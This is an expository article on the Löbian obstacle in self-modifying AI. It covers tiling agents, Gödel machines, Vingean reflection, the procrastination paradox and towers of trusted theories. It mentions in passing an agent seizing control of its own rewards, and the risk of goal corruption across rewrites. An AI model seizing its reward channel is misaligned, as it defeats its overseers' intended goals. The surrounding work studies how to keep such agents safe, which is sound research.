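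The chain of successors still ends if the first agent starts at an infinite level. The ordinal ω is the first number after all the finite ones, and PA+ω contains the axioms of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on. An agent that reasons in PA+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one. If it picks PA+1,000,000, at most 999,999 more successors can follow before the chain reaches PA. An agent at level ω+1 can first approve a successor at level ω, which then faces the same choice. The chain ends from any starting ordinal because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

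The limit on the number of rewrites might never matter in practice. An agent could pick level 10^100, which would be enough for a billion rewrites per second for far longer than the universe has existed. But two robots that both reason in PA+10^100 still couldn't act on each other's reports of proofs, because neither could trust a system as strong as its own.

### What a weaker theory can't prove

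A successor with a weaker theory may be faster than its parent, but it can prove less. For instance, PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, while PA doesn't.

Goodstein sequences are another example. To start one, we write a number in base 2, and write any exponents in base 2 as well. At the first step we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. At the next step we rewrite the result in base 3, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, or 2 + 1, we get

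3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0

Starting from 4, or 2², we first get 3³ − 1 = 26 and then 41, 60 and 83. The sequence grows for an extremely long time. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA can't prove this general statement. PA can prove it for each particular starting number, and it can even prove the following:

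for all n, PA proves that the sequence starting from n reaches 0

The soundness axioms of PA+1 let us remove the words "PA proves that" and so obtain Goodstein's theorem. PA has no such axioms, so we can't take this last step in PA.

Suppose a program computes Goodstein sequences for any number a customer enters. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can prove that the program will always finish, given unlimited time and memory. Its successor, which reasons in PA, can prove this only for one number at a time. The successor therefore has to reject any rewrite whose safety depends on the general statement, even though its parent could have approved it. Few practical programs depend on Goodstein's theorem, but similar gaps appear at every level. For example, PA+3 proves that PA+2 is consistent, which PA+2 doesn't prove.

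A parent agent can pass individual results on to its successor. If the parent reasons in PA+1, it can prove that PA with Goodstein's theorem added as an axiom is sound, so it can approve a successor that reasons in that system. But it can't pass on all of its soundness axioms for PA, because the successor would then reason in PA+1, which the parent can't prove sound.

Climbing to a higher level doesn't remove the gap between "every case is provable" and "every case is true". Weaver proves that it exists in every consistent theory S that contains PA and has a mechanical list of axioms. Take the statement "n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that each case of this statement is provable, by considering two possibilities:

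- If n doesn't code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, and S can reproduce the calculation.
- If n does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including this case.

If S could go from there to "no n codes a proof of 0 = 1", it would have proved its own consistency.

Recent work on programming languages also uses levels of this kind. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a tower of interpreters in which each level runs the one below. A gate between two levels accepts a change only if it comes with the required evidence, such as a machine-checked proof. A program can also change the gate's rules, but only through the gate one level up. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

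### Does the obstacle apply to beliefs?

The derivation of Löb's theorem uses only the sentence L and the three properties, and nothing about numbers. We can therefore replace "T proves" with "the agent believes" if the agent's beliefs have the same properties. The logician Raymond Smullyan pointed out this parallel in the 1980s. A reasoner of this kind can believe "if I believed φ, then φ would be true" only if it already believes φ. Smullyan calls a reasoner with this limit modest.

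In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) applies this to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ is true". By necessitation, the agent knows this axiom. If the logic also contains a sentence like L for every φ, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including both that the bridge is open and that it is closed.

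The usual logic of belief, KD45, has the weaker axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Necessitation again means that the agent believes the axiom. By Löb's theorem, it therefore believes a contradiction, which the axiom rules out.

Neither S5 nor KD45 contains sentences like L, so both are consistent as they stand. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents should include such sentences, since people can understand "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". This is a fair point about people. Ahrenbach also argues that logicians already accept self-referential statements when they define common knowledge, which is roughly "φ is true, and everyone knows this sentence". This argument is weaker, because adding common knowledge to a logic doesn't add L, and some consistent logics include both common knowledge and the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true.

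An agent can also avoid the conclusion by lacking one of the three properties. Most people fail to draw many of the consequences of their beliefs, so distribution doesn't hold for them. This may be why someone can say "my beliefs are generally reliable" without ending up believing everything. But an agent careful enough to verify its own code would probably come closer to having all three.

### What the model was for

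Yudkowsky didn't present the obstacle as a barrier to building AI. Yudkowsky's online announcement of the 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, called the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". In the discussion below it, Yudkowsky added that anyone who could build a safe self-modifying AI would by default have solved the problem, perhaps as a side effect of other work, and that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that studying the problem would bring such an AI closer.

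Yudkowsky compared the model with a method for playing perfect chess on a computer with unlimited power. The computer simply follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and works backwards. Knowing this method is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but someone who couldn't describe it would be too confused about chess to build a limited player. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought that people who couldn't explain how an idealised agent should trust its successor must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI, but conceded that the analogy might not hold.

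Proof became the standard out of concern that small risks add up over many rewrites. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the agent's goal. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that at least one has done so is about 63%. If the agent proves each rewrite safe, the main risk is that its axioms are false. This risk might be 1%, but it doesn't grow with each rewrite. Yudkowsky thought that something like proof might suit changes to the code that represents the goal, especially early on, because a computer chip behaves much more predictably than the outside world.

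One commenter objected that this model might be just one of perhaps ten billion equally plausible AI designs, so work on it was very unlikely to matter, and it might be better to wait until the actual design became clearer. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it lacks. AIXI, for example, made it easier to state the problem of an agent that seizes control of its own rewards. The draft used the Löbian obstacle to make the idea of tiling precise before turning to agents with probabilistic beliefs or limited computing power. Yudkowsky considered the probabilistic problem even more important.

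The reply convincingly defends the model as a research tool, but it doesn't show that future systems will meet the obstacle. A system that never tries to prove general claims about its successor won't meet it in this form. Fallenstein and Soares still expect the obstacle to matter. They argue that formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, so a self-improving system will probably use it whenever it needs very high confidence in some property of its next version. They also expect similar problems of self-reference in systems that don't rely on formal proofs. In a 2016 response published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, MIRI likewise wrote that the systems it had in mind didn't have to resemble theorem provers any more than humans do.

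Researchers have continued to work on the problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski asked for help developing decision theories that would approve of themselves on reflection, and trying to prove that agents using them would tile.

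## Does Löb's theorem stop a Gödel machine from rewriting its proof searcher?

Löb's theorem doesn't rule out every rewrite of the proof searcher, but it does remove the most natural justification for one, which is that the new searcher will act only on valid proofs. The machine can still make a rewrite if it can prove its target theorem without assuming the soundness of proofs that haven't been found yet. Whether it can depends on what the new software will do.

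### What different rewrites have to prove

| Rewrite | What the machine must prove |
|---|---|
| A faster searcher that delivers the same results at the same times | The old and new code are equivalent, and the saved time is worth something |
| A policy that never acts on another proof | The policy will earn more than waiting could |
| A program that will keep rewriting itself on the basis of proofs | The rewrites it will accept are good ones |

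The same code can fall into the first row or the last, depending on how the machine uses the time it saves. Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. Its searcher will prove a target theorem after 400,000 steps, and the machine will then make the rewrite. A change that doubles the searcher's speed is available now. If the machine spends the saved time on more searching, it will reach the same theorem after 200,000 steps. It can instead keep the searcher on its old schedule and give the saved time to the problem solver, which will then earn 1.1 per step until the rewrite. We assume this extra work doesn't affect what the searcher reads.

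| Effect of the later rewrite | Old searcher | Faster, saved time goes to searching | Faster, saved time goes to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises the reward to 2 per step | 1,600,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,640,000 |
| It ends all reward | 400,000 | 200,000 | 440,000 |

If the machine's theory is sound, the harmful rewrite never happens, because the target theorem needed to trigger it is false. But the machine can't prove that its theory is sound, so it has to consider both rows. Giving the time to the solver adds 40,000 in each row, and a proof of equivalence is enough to show this. Giving it to the searcher adds 200,000 in one row and loses 200,000 in the other.

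Schmidhuber gives doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher as an example of an easily justified rewrite. This is plausible if the saved time goes to the solver. If it goes to the searcher, the proof also has to show that finding proofs sooner is beneficial.

The difference matters because gains in search speed could compound. A machine might spend a quarter of its lifetime finding a way to double its search speed, the next eighth doubling it again, and the next sixteenth doubling it once more. Each stage would do as much searching as the previous one in half the time. A machine that gives all the time it saves to the solver never gets this acceleration.

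A policy that uses no further proofs avoids part of the problem. For instance, the machine can calculate what constantly pressing the rewarding lever will earn. It can also use the fact that no software could earn more than one reward per press to put an upper limit on the value of waiting, without trusting its old searcher.

### Where the target theorem fails

Now suppose the machine wants to replace its software p with p′, a Gödel machine with a better searcher and the same theory T. As before, S is the expected utility of switching and W is that of waiting. Let B be the expected utility of switching to a version of p′ that never rewrites itself again. The machine might try to prove its target theorem, S > W, as follows:

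1. p′ makes a rewrite only after T has proved a target theorem for it.
2. If T proves a target theorem, that theorem is true. **(This step fails.)**
3. So each rewrite that p′ makes is better than continuing without it, and S ≥ B.
4. B > W.
5. So S > W.

The machine can prove step 1 by reading the code of p′. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by working backwards from the machine's last rewrite. Step 2 is the soundness schema for T, restricted to target theorems. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of the schema only if T already proves the corresponding target theorem. The machine would therefore have to approve every possible rewrite of p′ in advance.

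Step 4 has a separate difficulty, because W includes all the rewrites that p would make if the machine waited. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an inconsistent machine might accept any policy, including the best one. If T were inconsistent, the old searcher might find a faulty proof in favor of a program that happened to be excellent. The machine can't rule this out in T, so it can't prove that switching is strictly better than waiting.

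This second difficulty also affects policies that never use another proof, unless the machine can limit the value of waiting, as it can with the lever.

If the machine's lifetime is finite and the axioms fully describe a deterministic world, T can in principle calculate S and W. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid a proof by this calculation, but writing it out would normally take longer than the lifetime it describes. Step 2 was supposed to provide a short cut around the calculation. Versions of Löb's theorem also exist for proofs of limited length, so a finite lifetime doesn't by itself make the short cut available.

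A Gödel machine may still make a substantial improvement to its searcher, because there may be some other proof that the improvement is useful. But the ordinary argument for expecting such improvements relies on step 2, so it gives us no reason to think the machine can find that proof.

### Can the doubts on both sides cancel?

One might object that the old code also acts on proofs it hasn't found yet, so staying with p is risky too if T is unsound. Perhaps the machine can then compare p with p′ without trusting either. Weaver confirms the premise, noting that an agent can't affirm the soundness of even the reasoning it used before a modification.

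The risks do cancel if both programs would make the same rewrites at the same times, which is why the machine could approve the faster searcher that kept to the old timetable. But if p′ searches in a different order, T doesn't rule out that p would find an excellent program and p′ a terrible one. Even if both would find the same rewrite, the machine can't determine whether finding it sooner is better without determining whether the rewrite is good. The objection therefore holds only for a narrow class of changes.

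A Gödel machine rewrites its code only when it proves a target theorem. If the Löbian obstacle blocks that proof, the machine keeps its old proof searcher by default, not because it has proved the old one safer. The obstacle is therefore no argument for leaving the code alone.

Weaver suggests forbidding the second agent to act, so that it only proves theorems for the first. The first agent then judges one reported proof at a time, instead of approving in advance every judgement the second might make. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

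*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that can rewrite the code it uses to find proofs, while a fixed program rechecks each proof in Lean, a widely used proof checker. The fixed program doesn't rely on the agent's reports of success, and it undoes or rejects any change it detects to the checking software. A bad rewrite may waste time or find fewer proofs, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted as long as the checker works and stays protected. The agent can therefore try a new search method without first proving that it is better.

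A Gödel machine could do something similar without rewriting itself. Its proof techniques can be any programs, so one of them could be a faster proof searcher that runs inside the original one. The machine wouldn't need to prove a target theorem before trying it. But the original searcher would still allocate time among the techniques, and the faster searcher could get only a tiny share.

### Is it enough to ignore unprovable improvements?

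Schmidhuber holds that a Gödel machine ignores improvements it can't prove useful, and that the proof for the first rewrite must already cover the later ones. He is right about what the proof has to show, but it doesn't follow that the machine can find such a proof.

His comparison with humans, who face the same limits of provability, is less convincing here. A programmer who believes that T is sound can accept step 2 without a proof in T and install p′. The machine isn't allowed to act on such a belief. Giving it a stronger theory would only lead back to a chain of successors with ever weaker theories.

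A more practical response is for the machine to propose only rewrites that are easy to verify, such as a faster sorting routine. For a more complicated program, it could divide the possible states of the world into a limited number of groups and work out which groups the program could move between. If no path leads from the present group to a dangerous one, the program is safe. Software engineers already use such methods on complex programs. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because they can choose programs that suit the method.

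This answer works well for changes whose effects the machine can trace, but less well if its successor will design another successor, and so on. The first version can't analyse the code of the millionth, which may use principles that nobody has discovered yet. The only argument available is that each version will approve a successor on good grounds, which brings back step 2. The obstacle is therefore more serious the more the machine leaves to later versions.

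*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that a purely syntactic logic, which only manipulates symbols, is a poor model of how an agent that is part of its world reasons, and that a better model would remove the basis for the problem. This may be right about agents in general, but a Gödel machine does decide by matching strings of symbols, since `check()` tests whether the last line of `proof` has the form of a target theorem. The objection is therefore a reason to design a different agent, but it doesn't remove the obstacle for a Gödel machine.

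### Reasoning about a more intelligent successor

The Vingean principle requires an agent to judge a more intelligent successor without predicting its particular actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this reasoning Vingean reflection. They compare a military drone with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Engineers might verify that the drone follows certain rules of engagement, but the general has far more freedom to devise unexpected strategies.

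People reason this way when they build a machine that outperforms them at some task. *Vingean reflection*, a LessWrong page, gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't predict its moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov. But they knew how the program searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win and would choose its moves effectively.

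Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to be able to argue that its successor reasons in a similar way, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. The Löbian obstacle blocks this argument in formal logic.

Standard expected utility theory doesn't help, because it violates the Vingean principle by assuming that the agent can work out what its successor will do. *Vingean Reflection*, a paper MIRI announced in 2015, reviews work on agents that use formal proofs instead. According to its abstract, real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but proofs seem to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

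### The suggester and the verifier

One example is Fallenstein and Soares's agent, which has a fallback action and an untrusted suggester. A verifier checks the suggester's proofs.

The agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a. The action includes the agent's next internal state, so a rewrite is one kind of action. Leaving the code unchanged counts as a rewrite into an identical agent. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of a, and fb(o) is the fallback action.

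Suppose a would install a new policy π′, with a new fallback fb′. To approve it, the agent needs to prove three statements:

```
(1)  EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))
(2)  P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, fb′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fb(o))
(3)  EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′))   for every o′
```

Here P′(o′) is the probability that the next observation is o′, and the sums cover all possible observations. EU′ is the expected utility at the next step. The symbol ∗ stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which the agent no longer simply observes and acts.

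Statement (1) describes what the rewrite does, and (2) means that following the new fallback would be at least as good as following the old one now. Statement (3) means that the successor never does worse than its own fallback. Together, the three statements imply the target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)).

Suppose the delivery robot's present fallback has an expected utility of 0.60. Ignoring breakdowns, there is an 80% chance of a clear road tomorrow and a 20% chance of roadworks. The new fallback has a utility of 0.7 on a clear road and 0.4 with roadworks, so its expected utility is 0.64. The successor will depart from this fallback only if it has a proof that another action is at least as good. The robot's designers therefore conclude that the rewrite is worth at least 0.64.

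The robot can prove (1) and (2) but not (3). It can't rule out that on a day with roadworks, the successor will find a faulty proof in favour of an action worth 0. The rewrite would then be worth only 0.56, less than the present fallback. The robot therefore has to reject a successor with the same design, the same theory and a better fallback. Fallenstein and Soares regard such rewrites as obviously safe, but an agent using the set theory ZFC can't justify them with this argument.

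If a Gödel machine finds no acceptable rewrite, it continues as a Gödel machine, so its fallback is also an agent that acts on proofs. The machine therefore has difficulty with both sides of its target theorem, whereas the simpler agent in the model can choose a fallback that it understands completely, such as doing nothing.

### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom that the theory's own theorems are true is an obvious remedy, but it makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an example that needs very little logic. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code.

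Pressing is the fallback and has a utility of 1. To justify waiting, the agent has to prove that waiting is also worth at least 1. It considers what its successor might do:

- If the successor presses the button, waiting is worth 1.
- If the successor waits, it must have proved that waiting is worth at least 1. The agent trusts the successor's proofs, so this is true.

Waiting is therefore worth at least 1 in both cases, so the agent waits. At the next step, its successor reasons the same way and waits too. No agent ever presses the button, although every one of them has "proved" that it will be pressed.

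In this argument, each agent leaves the task to the next, and nothing establishes that any of them will do it. It's like a recursive program with no base case. A deadline would supply one. If step 10 were the last chance, the agent at step 10 would have to press the button, and the nine agents before it would be right to rely on this.

The paradox also depends on relaxing the target theorem from > to ≥. Pressing the button later is only as good as pressing it now, so a machine that required a strict gain couldn't use this argument. But a small bonus for waiting would restore the paradox. If pressing the button at step n were worth 2 − 2^(−n), the values would be 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Waiting one more step would always seem strictly better, and an agent that always waited would get nothing.

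An agent that uses ZFC can't trust its successor in this way, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC. Any remedy for the obstacle has to let an agent approve good successors without letting it put off its task forever. The paradox doesn't depend on formal proof, because enough trust in the successor's reasoning is sufficient to produce it.

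### Continue, Quit or Explode

Agents that share one theory can sometimes trust each other without any new axiom. The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes an endless sequence of agents A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each of which chooses one of three actions:

| Action of agent n | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Quit | 0 |
| Explode | −10 |
| Continue | 2^(−n) plus the payoff of agent n + 1 |

If every agent continues, A₁ gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which adds up to 1. If A₁ continues and A₂ explodes, A₁ gets −9.5. All the agents should therefore continue, but each needs some assurance that the next one will too.

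The agents all reason in Peano arithmetic (PA). Each goes through a list of claims of the form "this action is worth at least u" in a fixed order, and takes the first action whose claim PA proves.

Suppose the first claim on A₂'s list is that exploding is worth at least 0. The claim is false, so A₂ won't explode if PA is consistent. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove the claim, and A₂ would explode. PA can't prove its own consistency, so A₁ can't prove that A₂ won't explode, and it can't prove that continuing is worth more than −9.5. A₁ can prove that quitting is worth 0, so it quits if its own list includes this claim. If all the agents are built this way, A₂ would also have quit, so A₁ would have earned 0.5 by continuing.

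Now suppose each agent first tests a value for continuing that is slightly below the true one. For example, A₁ tests whether continuing is worth at least 0.9, A₂ tests 0.45, and A₃ tests 0.225. Let C be the statement that every agent continues. If PA proves C, it also proves that A₁ gets 1 by continuing, A₂ gets 0.5, and so on. All the first tests then succeed, so every agent continues and C is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, and all the agents continue.

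Löb's theorem makes trust possible here because the agents' choices depend on the proof that the theorem supplies. According to the post, some lists can also safely begin with a false claim about quitting. If PA were inconsistent, A₂ would then quit instead of exploding, and A₁ would still get 0.5.

But the payoffs are the same in all these cases, and the agents' success depends on the order in which they test their claims. A designer would have to arrange the lists so that even an inconsistent theory leads to a harmless action. The post concludes that this kind of argument isn't a robust foundation for Vingean reflection.

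## Which logics let an agent approve a successor as strong as itself?

Trust is fragile when it depends on the order in which agents test their claims, so researchers have looked for theories in which trust doesn't depend on such details. No consistent theory as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA) can contain its own soundness schema. Each proposal therefore changes what the agent trusts or what it must prove before it acts.

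### Three repairs that fail

Let Safe(a) mean, as before, that action a achieves the goal or disturbs nothing. If a robot may act only on a proof of Safe(a), we could try to relax the rule so that provable approval also counts as approval:

OK(a) ↔ Safe(a) ∨ □OK(a)

OK(a) is meant to let the robot remove one □ after another until it reaches an actual proof of safety. But □OK(a) → OK(a) follows directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem the robot's theory proves OK(a) for every action, including driving into the river. OK(a) behaves like Henkin's sentence. The LessWrong post *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a guide to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, lists this approach among the ideas that don't work.

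The draft gives a version of the rule that works for agents that treat changes to their own code differently from actions in the world. Such an agent must prove that an outside action achieves the goal, but for a rewrite it only has to prove that the new code will follow the same two-part rule, which it can do by reading the code. The obstacle returns when the agent builds a second robot, because that is an outside action. The distinction is also easy to get around, because an agent forbidden to make some change to its code could build a device that makes the change.

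Another idea is an endless tower of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which trusts the next instead of itself:

T_n = PA + "if T_{n+1} proves φ, then φ", for every φ

This tower has no last level, unlike the chain from PA+3 down to PA. The axioms of T₀ mention T₁, whose axioms mention T₂, and so on without end. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though the definition looks circular.

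The tower fails because its levels are too similar. If we take a proof in T₀ and raise every theory number in it by one, we get a proof in T₁. T₀ can verify this, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, T₁ is too. T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument applies at every level.

*Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers a similar tower of languages, in which each language can describe truth in the languages after it. Each theory can then prove the next one sound, which leads to the same contradiction.

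Weaver suggested a third repair, though he didn't consider it sufficient. The agent may take an action a if it proves Safe(a), □Safe(a), □□Safe(a), and so on, with any number of boxes. Suppose the robot sees a theorem prover display a lemma and the number 3, meaning the prover has established □□□ of the lemma. If the lemma implies that crossing the bridge is safe, the robot can derive □□□□Safe(cross), which permits it to cross.

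*Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post from the December 2013 MIRI workshop, describes a case where the display shows the lemma without the number. The robot then knows only that some number exists, which isn't enough. The same problem stops a parent from approving a successor. The parent knows that its successor will act on a proof of some height, but it can't derive a particular height from "it is provable that some height works".

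The post defends the robot's caution with a story about a mathematician who believes a theorem because her thesis advisor does. The advisor, who reasons by the same rules, believes it because of an earlier advisor, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone has a reason to believe the theorem, but nobody has ever proved it. Having each prover display a number prevents this. A prover that relies on another's display of 1,584 must display at least 1,585, so the chain has to end at someone with an actual proof. The post concludes that a good remedy probably needs some quantity that decreases along the chain, though not necessarily the strength of the theory.

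### A tower with a guard

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the tower by attaching a condition to each level's trust. Let Guard(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The new tower is

T_n = PA + "if Guard(n), then if T_{n+1} proves φ, then φ", for every φ

A finite calculation can check whether a given n codes a proof that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, no n does, so each T_n can prove Guard(n) and trust everything that T_{n+1} proves. But T₀ can't prove that the guard holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. T₀ therefore can't show that raising all the theory numbers in a proof is harmless, so the old contradiction no longer arises.

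To see that T₀ is consistent, suppose it isn't:

1. If T₀ proves 0 = 1, the proof uses a false axiom.
2. The axioms of PA are true, so the false axiom must be one of the trust axioms. It can be false only if Guard(0) holds and T₁ proves some φ that is false.
3. So T₁ also proves a false statement, and by the same argument Guard(1) holds and T₂ proves a false statement, and so on.
4. So Guard(n) holds for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.

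This argument can be carried out in PA⁺, a theory slightly stronger than PA that can express truth for arithmetic. If T₀ were inconsistent, PA⁺ could prove that it was and, by this argument, prove that ZF is consistent. But ZF proves that PA⁺ is sound for arithmetic, so ZF would prove its own consistency. This is impossible if ZF is consistent, so in that case T₀ is consistent too.

The guard has to refer to a theory that the tower can't prove consistent. The *Walkthrough* reports that another guard, "n does not code a PA proof that PA is consistent", fails. T₀ trusts T₁, which contains PA, so T₀ can prove that PA is consistent and therefore, by Gödel's theorem, that no such PA proof exists. The guard then provably holds at every level, and the tower collapses like the one without guards.

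With ZF in the guard, the agent's trust in its successor comes with a false belief. T₀ proves that the tower would be contradictory if the guard held at every level, so it also proves that the guard fails somewhere, which means that ZF is inconsistent. Every other level proves the same false statement. As with the advisors in the story, each theory's claim is backed by the next one's proof, but none of them derives an actual contradiction from ZF.

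Like the earlier machine with a false axiom about PA, an agent with this belief may wait forever for a reward that depends on finding the contradiction. It can likewise put off pressing a button by planning to press it when the contradiction turns up.

The successors aren't quite as strong as their parents either, because T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and T₁ can't. This still improves on the finite chain, since there is always another level and no level is weaker than PA.

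### Can every theory in the tower be true?

A cleverer guard wouldn't solve the problem. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the result that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Because 2-consistency is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness, a tower of sound theories that each fully trusted the next would be such a sequence. So in any tower that a program can generate, either some theory is unsound or the trust is only partial.

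Łełyk and Walsh ask whether more complicated sequences, which no program can list, escape the limit. The answer depends partly on how the sequence is encoded in arithmetic. Such sequences are unlikely to help an agent, which has to be able to write down its successor's axioms.

But partial trust is possible. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes a sequence, found with Paul Christiano, in which every theory is true. According to Fallenstein and Soares, each theory can trust the next about statements of the form "for every m, P(m)", where a program can check P(m) for any given m. "At every step m, the robot is out of the river" has this form, but "the button will be pressed at some step" doesn't.

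If a statement of the form "for every m, P(m)" is false, it has a counterexample, and PA can prove by calculation that the counterexample holds. A theory that contains PA and proves the false statement is therefore inconsistent. So every statement of this form that a consistent theory containing PA proves is true. Such a theory can still prove other false statements, such as that a certain program halts, because no counterexample can refute a false claim of halting.

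Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent with discounted rewards can put its target theorem into the required form. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the weights of the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After T steps, all the remaining weights add up to 2^(−T). The statement that action a is at least as good as the fallback f is then equivalent to

for all T and T′: (value of a in the first T steps) + 2^(−T) ≥ (value of f in the first T′ steps)

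If the rewards are computable fractions, a program can check this for any given T and T′. Suppose a is worth 0.60 and f is worth 0.61. After eight steps, the remaining weights add up to about 0.004. The left side is then at most 0.604 and the right side is at least 0.606, so the false claim fails within eight steps.

An agent with these theories can justify an unlimited series of rewrites without believing anything false. Discounting also removes the reason to delay pressing the button, as long as pressing it later earns less. But the agent can't accept a successor's proof that something will eventually happen unless the proof includes a deadline. This rules out some goals, though people rarely give machines tasks that could take unlimited time.

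### One theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to PA (or to another theory that is true of the natural numbers). κ stands for some natural number, but the axioms don't determine which one. In the resulting theory T_κ, □ means provability in T_κ itself, and there is a new axiom for every statement φ(κ):

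κ > 0 → ( □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1) )

T_κ has an axiom that if T_κ proves a statement about κ, and κ > 0, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. For a statement φ that doesn't mention κ, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0 and φ is provable, then φ". T_κ would be inconsistent if it could prove κ > 0, but it can't.

We can show that T_κ is consistent by induction on the value of κ:

- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are trivially true. Every theorem of T_κ is therefore true when κ is 0.
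- Suppose every theorem is true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. If T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. Since κ − 1 is n, φ(κ − 1) is true, as the axiom requires. Every theorem is therefore also true when κ is n + 1.

So every theorem of T_κ is true whatever the value of κ. T_κ therefore can't prove κ > 0, which is false when κ is 0. Unlike the guarded tower, T_κ never proves a false statement about ordinary arithmetic.

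Suppose robot A wants to build robot B, B wants to build C, and C wants to build D. Let S(a, m) mean that after action a starts, all the robots stay out of the river for at least m steps. Each robot may take an action a only if T_κ proves S(a, κ). Building a robot takes one step and happens safely in a garage, and a robot that takes no action stays parked. A can reason as follows:

1. If κ = 0, then S(build B, κ) covers no steps, so it is trivially true.
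2. If κ > 0, B will take an action b only if T_κ proves S(b, κ). By the new axiom, S(b, κ − 1) is then true.
3. One safe step in the garage and κ − 1 safe steps afterwards make κ safe steps.
4. So S(build B, κ) is true in both cases.

A has now proved what its rule requires, so it may build B. B can use exactly the same proof to approve C, and C can use it to approve D. If κ were 3, the guarantees would run out like this:

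| Action | Safe steps A can count on from the start of the action |
|---|---|
| A builds B | 3 |
| B builds C | 2 |
| C builds D | 1 |
| D's first action | 0 |

A's guarantee would then not cover what D does. But the theorem is true for any number κ, so we can conclude from outside the theory that the robots never drive into the river. A can't draw this conclusion itself, because it can't prove that the guarantee lasts beyond κ steps.

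κ also supplies the decreasing quantity that the story of the thesis advisors calls for. Suppose an agent may leave a button for its successor only if T_κ proves that the button will be pressed. If the successor follows the same rule, the agent can prove only that the button will be pressed if κ > 0. This falls short of what the rule requires, so the agent presses the button.

The main objection is that κ has no clear meaning. The *Walkthrough* asks what the number would represent to a rational agent, and what it would mean for an agent to really believe T_κ. Nothing in the agent or its environment determines a value for κ, even if we read it as the number of steps for which the agent's reasoning can be trusted. The *Walkthrough* therefore calls the construction a technical victory and not a realistic design.

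Sensors cause another difficulty, because a successor may act on information its parent doesn't have. The parent could approve the successor separately for every combination of readings, but 20 yes-or-no sensors have more than a million combinations. In the draft, a general argument that covers all readings at once requires full set theory. The parent's own parent then needs a stronger set theory, and so on, so the chain is finite again. According to the *Walkthrough*, κ could probably solve this too, but nobody had written out a proof.

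### From provable to assertible

Weaver's main proposal puts a new notion between "provable" and "true". He calls a sentence assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Write △A for "A is assertible". The axioms are as follows, where ∀n means "for every n" and ∃n means "for some n":

```
(1)  △(A ∨ B)   ↔  △A ∨ △B
(2)  △(A ∧ B)   ↔  △A ∧ △B
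(3)  ∃n △A(n)   →  △(∃n A(n))
(4)  △(∀n A(n)) ↔  ∀n △A(n)
(5)  △(A → B)   →  (△A → △B)
(6)  A          →  △A
```

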